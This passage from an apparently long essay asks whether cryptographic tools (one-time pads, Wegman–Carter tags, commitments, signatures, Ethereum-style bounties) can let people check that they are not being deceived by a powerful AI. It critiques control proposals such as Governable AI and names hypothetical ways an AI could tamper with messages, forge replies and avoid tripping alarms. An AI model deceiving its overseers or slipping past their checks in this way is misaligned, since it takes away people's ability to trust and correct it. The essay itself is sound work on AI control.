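The new method for 3-SAT need not make hash functions easier to reverse. Reversing a hash function can be translated into 3-SAT, as can many other problems in cryptography, but the translation produces a very large formula. Suppose that the formula for reversing SHA-256 had 50,000 variables and that the new method took 2^(n/log₂ n) steps for n variables, a rate invented for illustration. The method would need about 2³²⁰⁰ steps, whereas guessing inputs takes about 2²⁵⁶. The number field sieve also attacks RSA in less than exponential time, and people have coped with that for decades by using longer keys.

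The refutation undermines the practice of treating a problem as safe because it seems to need exponential time. CIRG mentions that researchers have already used the refutation to build slightly faster attacks on structured lattices, using ordinary computers, but does not list these attacks among its reasons for concern about the standards.

The larger question, P versus NP, was still open in early December 2026. It asks whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Signatures are easy to check, and the colleague's software does so every month. If P equalled NP, there would be an efficient method of forging any digital signature and reversing any hash function, although a method that is efficient in the mathematical sense could still be too slow to use. In November, Eisele writes, Anthropic reported that Claude had proved that VP and VNP, the algebraic versions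 of P and NP, are different. The proof does not settle the original question.

A proof that P and NP differ wouldn't make signatures safe either. It would show that some problems are hard in their worst cases, but keys are chosen at random, and the random cases might still be easy. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described several possible worlds, any of which might be ours. In one of them, Minicrypt, some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, but public-key encryption, which lets strangers send each other secrets, is impossible. People there could still sign messages, because signatures need only such functions. A survival check based on signatures therefore relies on a somewhat weaker assumption than private communication between strangers does.

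### Keys that no amount of computing can break

Some methods, such as the one-time pad, need no hardness assumption. The sender writes the message as digits, adds a random key digit to each and keeps only the last digit of each sum. If the message digit is 4 and the key digit is 9, the sender transmits 3. An eavesdropper who sees the 3 learns nothing about the message digit, because each of the ten possible message digits fits with exactly one key digit, and all the key digits were equally likely.

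The key has to be random, secret and never reused. During the Second World War, a Soviet supplier printed some pages of key twice, and American codebreakers eventually read parts of thousands of messages.

A pad hides a message but doesn't show who wrote it. If the AI knows that the message digit is 4, it can lower the digit on its way through the network from 3 to 2, and the colleague will read a 3. For a survival check, the more useful tool is a one-time message authentication code, which Mark Wegman and Lawrence Carter developed around 1980. Duarte and her colleague share two random numbers, a and b, and agree on a prime p. To send a message m, written as a number, she also sends the tag

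t = a × m + b (the remainder after division by p)

If p = 101, a = 37 and b = 58, the message 5 gives a sum of 243 and a tag of 41. An AI that sees the message and the tag knows one equation that a and b satisfy, but every value of a still fits with some b. If it wants to send the message 6 instead, all 101 possible tags are equally likely to be right, so it has a 1 in 101 chance of guessing the right one. With a prime of about 128 bits, the chance is negligible however powerful the computer. But if Duarte reused a and b to send the message 6, with its tag of 78, the AI could subtract one equation from the other and find that a is 37.

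Every message therefore uses up some of the key, which makes the key hard to memorize. With a 128-bit prime and a new a and b each month, ten years of replies would take 30,720 random bits, or nearly 3,300 words from the list of 676 that Bonneau and Schechter used. Their participants learned six words from that list. A standard way to shorten the key is to keep a and change only b, which roughly halves the total. Duarte could also accept a smaller prime, since a wrong tag raises the alarm and the AI gets one guess a month. With a prime of about 20 bits and the same a throughout, each guess would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right, and the ten-year key would be around 257 words. That is close to the length of the Gettysburg Address, but the words would be in random order, and she would have to multiply six-digit numbers by hand.

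Writing the numbers down would be far easier, but then someone could copy the paper. The colleague also has to keep the same numbers, because no public-key signature is secure against a computer with unlimited power. Such a computer could try every possible private key until it found one that matched the public key. So Duarte has to choose between a public key that the colleague doesn't have to hide and a secret that the AI can't compute.

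Threshold secret sharing also remains secure against unlimited computing power, but it does not by itself detect a holder who submits a false share. In the earlier example, the shares 11, 15 and 19 lay on the line y = 7 + 4x. If the second person submits 16, the first two shares give the secret as 6 instead of 7, with no sign of an error. Adding the third share reveals that a share is false, because the three points no longer lie on one line, but it does not show who lied. Known extensions attach authentication codes to the shares so that the other holders can identify a false one.

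### Why no commitment is perfect

A commitment cannot be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. Suppose an analyst commits to "the incumbent loses" and publishes the value c. If c hides the prediction perfectly, a different random number would give the same c for "the incumbent wins". An analyst with unlimited computing power could find that number and open the commitment either way. If the commitment is perfectly binding, only one prediction fits c, so a reader with unlimited computing power could find it by trying every possibility.

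A designer can choose whether to protect the hiding or the binding. Torben Pedersen's widely used 1991 scheme hides perfectly, but its binding depends on the kind of problem Shor's method solves. If a holder used it for a phrase in 2026, a quantum computer in 2036 could not recover the phrase from the commitment, but whoever made the commitment could use the computer to open it to any phrase. With a perfectly binding scheme, the date and content would stay fixed, but the AI might read the phrase before it was revealed.

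In the early 1990s some researchers hoped that quantum physics would remove this choice, as it had allowed new ways of distributing keys, and a 1993 protocol seemed to succeed. Dominic Mayers and, separately, Hoi-Kwong Lo and Hoi Fung Chau then proved that no such protocol can work. After the commitment, the committer and the receiver each hold some quantum particles. If the commitment hides perfectly, the receiver's particles look identical whether the committer chose 0 or 1. The committer can then turn one case into the other by acting only on the particles they kept. A cheating committer can therefore delay every measurement and choose between 0 and 1 just before opening the commitment.

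The theorem does not apply to protocols that rely on the speed of light, in which agents at separate sites must answer before a signal could pass between them. In 2016, researchers in Geneva maintained one such commitment for 24 hours. This required constant exchanges between sites several kilometres apart, which is very different from one person committing to a phrase for ten years.

### Does intelligence help?

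Vermeer and Heitzenrater test the limits of these tools by giving an eavesdropping AI, AIvan, new powers while two people, Alice and Bob, add layers of defence. They argue that each layer makes the AI use more time, computing or energy and raises the chance that someone will notice.

Nothing discovered in 2026 affects the final layer, a one-time pad, if it is used properly, though Alice and Bob have to exchange the pad beforehand by some route that AIvan can't watch. The earlier layers look weaker. Taking equipment offline did not protect Iran's uranium enrichment plant from Stuxnet, a worm written by humans that probably arrived on a USB stick. The protection from adopting post-quantum algorithms depends on which algorithm is chosen. If Alice and Bob had chosen HAWK in early 2026, they would have been relying on a scheme that an AI could weaken for $100,000.

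The point about detection doesn't hold for a mathematical attack, because an AI can work on Duarte's public key inside its own data centre without touching anything of hers that she could monitor. Speed is also a problem. Vermeer and Heitzenrater imagine defenders who observe, respond and adapt, but a general move to new signatures is expected to last into the 2030s, while the HAWK attack took 60 hours.

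In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) go further and claim security against an infinitely intelligent AI. They would place a simple checking module between the AI and the machines it controls, such as a car's brakes. The module tests each command against rules that people have signed with keys kept offline, and replaces a forbidden command with a safe one. They argue that cryptography stops the AI from altering the rules or the module. However intelligent the attacker, the only way to break a sound cryptographic system is to try every key. For a 256-bit key, that would take eight billion people with powerful computers about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years.

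The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't measure the security of signatures, because nobody attacks an RSA key by trying every key. The number field sieve, which people found through mathematical reasoning, needs about 2¹¹⁷ steps for a 2,048-bit key, vastly fewer than 2²⁰⁴⁸. The attack on HAWK likewise removed 26 bits of work without faster hardware. Wang and colleagues make their claim conditional on the hardness assumptions staying valid, which makes it nearly true by definition. But their examples of well-established assumptions are factoring, discrete logarithms and elliptic curves. Shor's method defeats all of these, and Prince named two systems built on them in December 2026.

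They also assume that the AI can't attack the hardware directly and that people can write adequate rules. The first assumption is reasonable for a car, but much less so for an AI that runs the factories that make the module's chips.

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives an earlier, more careful version of the argument, that no AI, however intelligent, can "do what is provably impossible". This applies fully to the one-time pad, the one-time authentication code and secret sharing, because their security has been proved. No public-key signature scheme has such a proof, and finding one would also settle P versus NP. Even a perfect proof covers only what it describes. An AI can't guess the tag for a message it hasn't seen Duarte authenticate, but it can watch her compute the tag.

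### A reward for breaking the cryptography

A bounty might reveal when a signature scheme fails, even if nobody can prove that the scheme is safe. *Cryptographic canaries and backups*, a 2018 proposal for the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, suggests offering about 50,000 ether to anyone who shows that a particular scheme is in danger. A claimant might have to produce a signature for a public key derived from the phrase "Come at me, bro". Nobody chose a private key for it, so a valid signature would show that somebody had broken the scheme. Claimants would first publish a hash commitment to stop others from stealing their answer. After a successful claim, the network would automatically switch to a safer backup.

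Solving the puzzle should be easier than breaking a real key, so that the alarm sounds before anyone is at risk. Choosing the difficulty is hard because nobody knows how much time will pass between the puzzle being solved and a real key being broken.

One reader raised a more basic objection. An attacker with a secret quantum computer could gain far more by breaking everything than by claiming the reward, and researchers with nothing to hide would announce their success anyway. The proposer answered that companies would enjoy the publicity and that governments probably had better targets than Ethereum. Past cases give the objection some support. In 2013 the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd set up bounties for breaking several hash functions. Somebody claimed the SHA-1 bounty in February 2017, on the day researchers published two files with the same hash, so people learned nothing from the claim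 that was not already in the news. The AI companies that found weaknesses in 2026 reported them to the US government, and the public found out only when the government and the companies chose to speak.

A contributor who returned to the discussion eight years later distinguished two kinds of failure. When a scheme weakens gradually, as SHA-1 did, researchers publish better and better attacks, and a bounty on a deliberately weakened version can reveal the trend. After a complete break, the attacker has the real private key. Nobody can distinguish the attacker's signatures from the owner's, so they can't trigger a bounty or penalty. The contributor suggested signing everything with two unrelated schemes, one based on lattices and one on hashes, so that an attacker would have to break both. In early tests, checking the combined signature took about 4.2 times as long as checking a single one.

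An AI that wants Duarte's replies to keep passing has no reason to claim the bounty. It already runs most of the country's factories, so it doesn't need the money, and claiming it would warn every verifier to stop trusting the signatures the AI could forge. Her colleague could check each month that the bounty was unclaimed before opening her reply, and still know no more about who had signed it.
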